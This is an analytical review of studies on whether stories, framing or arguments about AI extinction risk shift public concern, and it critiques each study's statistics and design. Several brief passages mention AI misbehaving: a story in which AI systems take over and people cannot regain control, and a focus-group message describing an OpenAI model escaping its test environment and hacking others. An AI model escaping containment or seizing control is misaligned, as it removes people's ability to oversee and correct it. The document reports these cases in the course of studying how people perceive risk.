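Readers also rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk seemed. About −0.04 of the total effect of −0.06 came through vividness, and almost none came through control. The researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the effect, since the remaining −0.02 could be chance. That conclusion is a little strong, because the remainder is about a third of the estimated effect. The researchers also varied the victim rather than vividness itself, so readers may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them.

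Most of the stories came from news reports. The one exception, a hypothetical story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the most compelling. The result should encourage fiction writers, but a nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon. A commenter on the same post doubted that the result applied to the risk of losing control of AI, where very specific stories seemed to backfire. The experiment also tested stories about individuals against statistics, which isn't quite the same as testing narrative against explanation.

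### Science fiction and "killer robots"

In the 2010s, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons called them "killer robots", and their opponents accused them of using science fiction to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They compared the terms "autonomous weapons" and "killer robots". They also asked half the sample first about the science fiction films and series they had seen and then about the weapons, and reversed the order for the other half.

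Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor reminding people of science fiction made a significant difference overall. Carpenter's account of an earlier survey makes it clearer that people disliked the weapons under either name. One sentence in the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science site, could be misread as saying that people accepted the weapons once they heard them called killer robots.

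People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. But Young and Carpenter couldn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen, so something else about these fans may explain their views. The effect of question order also appeared only among the keenest fans, who were a small part of the sample. Nobody in the survey had used a modern chatbot, so the survey can't show how a reference to *The Terminator* affects people now.

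### Three minutes of reading

Two small experiments compared a story with other ways of explaining the risks of advanced AI. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. One reported experts' warnings, and another explained why AI systems might take their goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last was a story in which companies train away every visible fault in their AI systems, until the systems run everything and people can't take back control.

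Readers of the story had the largest average increase in concern, at 1.88 on Wilson's scale, compared with 1.24 for readers of the text about literal goals. But each text had only 25 readers, and differences this large would appear about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

Wilson also found that 79% of participants reported more concern. He asked them how the text had changed their concern but didn't measure it beforehand, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family, who may have wanted to please him. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. He cites an effect size, Cohen's *f* of 0.228, as evidence of a moderate impact on concern, but that figure measures how much the effects of the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

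Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar test on people who work with AI. He asked 111 of them, mostly academics, how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Each then read one of four excerpts and rated the statements again. The excerpts included an argument by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction.

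Participants' opinions hardly changed, and Field suggests that they had settled worldviews. The scenario's readers reacted much like the readers of the *WIRED* article, and participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One person dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each excerpt, so Field would probably have missed a modest difference between excerpts. The excerpts also made different arguments, so even a large difference might not have been due to storytelling.

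Field's detailed results show that 21% of these experts had good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract overstates the experts' unfamiliarity with the idea by reporting that only 21% had heard of it. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. A good explanation might therefore worry them more, but it is also possible that only people who are already worried read about the subject.

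### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the talk.

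For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

These figures differ so much because the median can move only in jumps. With 89 people ranked by their answers, the median is the 45th person's answer. If 44 people had chosen ranges above 60% and the 45th had moved up one range from 40–60%, the median would have jumped from 50% to 70%, while the mean would have risen by 20/89, or about 0.2 points. The mean is a better guide here, but it is also rough, because moving up one range counts as 10 to 20 points however little the person's opinion changed.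 After the event, 35% of the audience still chose a range below 40%.

The table shows who changed their answers. The numbers of people follow from the percentages that Kestin and Soares give for each group.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
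| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

Among people with a little familiarity, 60% moved up and nobody moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up. This would make sense if the experts already knew the arguments and the newcomers didn't. Two experts moved down, but that is too few to mean much. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event. Some who were shaken by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much about the subject, which could explain part of the pattern.

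The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The matched sample is also missing about half of the attendees, who may have reacted differently.

The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. People who have just heard an hour-long talk about extinction may give a higher number because they can tell what the speaker hopes for, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares report that their data favour an upward shift by 3,734 to 1. This figure leaves out the 54 people who didn't change their answers. For the other 35, it compares a 29-in-35 chance that each person's answer would go up with an even chance that it would go up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the imbalance,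 but the calculation can't show whether people were persuaded or just being polite.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin ran the conversation. Their involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, and they acknowledge the self-selection and social pressure. But they lead with a median of 70%, and an independent team might have led with the fact that most people's answers stayed the same.

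Earlier studies had the same weakness. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* describes a test from around the end of 2022 in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI risk. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The group's follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, reports increases of about 4 to 11 points among 350 Americans in April 2023, with the largest after an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. The questions differed from Harvard's, but the first study's gain of nearly 7 points is close to the 6-point gain at Harvard. A short article may raise estimates about as much as an hour with an author, or part of both increases may come from asking people the same question twice.

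In those studies, the share of participants who listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The organisation called this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure as 34%, so the idea would now be new to fewer readers.

### Machines that "think"

Critics worry that describing an AI as thinking, wanting or deciding, as storytellers are tempted to do, makes people overestimate it. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. In one, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers analysed answers from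 718 Americans who had each read seven or eight pages in one version.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who should take responsibility for harms, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis of no difference for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. Unlike a merely non-significant result, this is evidence that any immediate effect is small. But it comes from a single session with neutral articles, which gives readers much less exposure than a novel narrated by a machine.

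Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, made from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. The evidence on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive.

The researchers compared these readers only with their own answers from before reading. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same. In a short writing task, the Doomsday readers described a chatbot in more human-like terms after reading. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere they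 call a Bayes factor of 2.9 weak.

They suggest that a text's content may matter more than its style. That is plausible, and it would mean that writers needn't worry about every use of a word like "wants". But the Doomsday packet differed from the neutral articles in both subject and tone, so the experiment can't show which changed people's minds.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

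In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, reports that a week later the *Washington Post* quoted people who compared the worry about extinction to a religion. If critics of this worry are right, a successful story about superintelligence could do harm by drawing attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

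The accusation depends on several causal claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the fast development then raised the fear. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms.

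In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

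Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms after seeing the headlines. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

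Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still look significant at the usual 5% level, so they adjusted their p-values. After this adjustment, the result that favours the critics narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, which shows no consistent sign of distraction. In the third experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

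Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but policymakers with limited time have to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, a claim that can't be tested by showing headlines to survey participants.

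### From concern to a signature

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes a March 2026 trial that, unlike most, asked participants to take action. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

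The index probably ranks the harms against one another, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it. The figure for signatures covers all the participants together, so it doesn't show which text led people to sign. Extinction motivated people least in both this trial and the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but jobs came first in that test and did only moderately well here.

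After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, the American research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophes. This order forms a short plot in which each danger makes the next easier to believe. But focus groups can't show how much the order matters. Testing that would require giving some people the same material in a different order.

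### The comparison nobody has made

The table separates tests that included a story from tests of arguments, labels and other framing.

| Test of | Study | What it compared | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Ward and colleagues | One victim or statistics | Concern | Same session |
| Story | Wilson | A story or three other texts | Reported change in concern and policy support | Same session |
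| Story | Field | A scenario or three other texts | Belief | Same session |
| Framing | Young and Carpenter | Two names for the weapons, and reminders of science fiction | Policy support | Same session |
| Argument | Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after an article or video | Belief and, in 2023, support for a moratorium | Same session |
| Argument | Kestin and Soares | Before and after a book event | Belief and priority | Same evening |
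| Framing | Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording | Belief | Same session |
| Argument | Hou and colleagues | Before and after the Doomsday packet | Belief | Same session |
| Framing | Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about different risks or benefits, or none | Mainly belief, with some questions on policy and a petition | Same session |
| Framing | Social Change Lab | Texts about different harms | Willingness to act, and a petition | By the end of the study |

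None of these studies gave people the same argument about AI as a story and as exposition, and then questioned them again weeks later. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a suitable design, but they didn't test AI risk or follow up with participants.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. One group could read the story about Ruth and the disappearing complaint form, another a plain explanation of the same fault in training, and a third something unrelated. All three groups would then say whether training can reward the wrong behaviour, explain how, give their views on testing AI systems before release, and decide whether to email a politician. The researchers would repeat the questions two months later, because by then people might have forgotten the explanation, or might remember the flood in the story but not the fault in training.

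An experiment comparing a story with exposition would need many more people than Wilson or Field had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. If a story's advantage over exposition is about 0.15 SD, as in research on other subjects, that means about 700 people per group. If half of them don't return for the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 1,400 per group, or 4,200 across three groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment.
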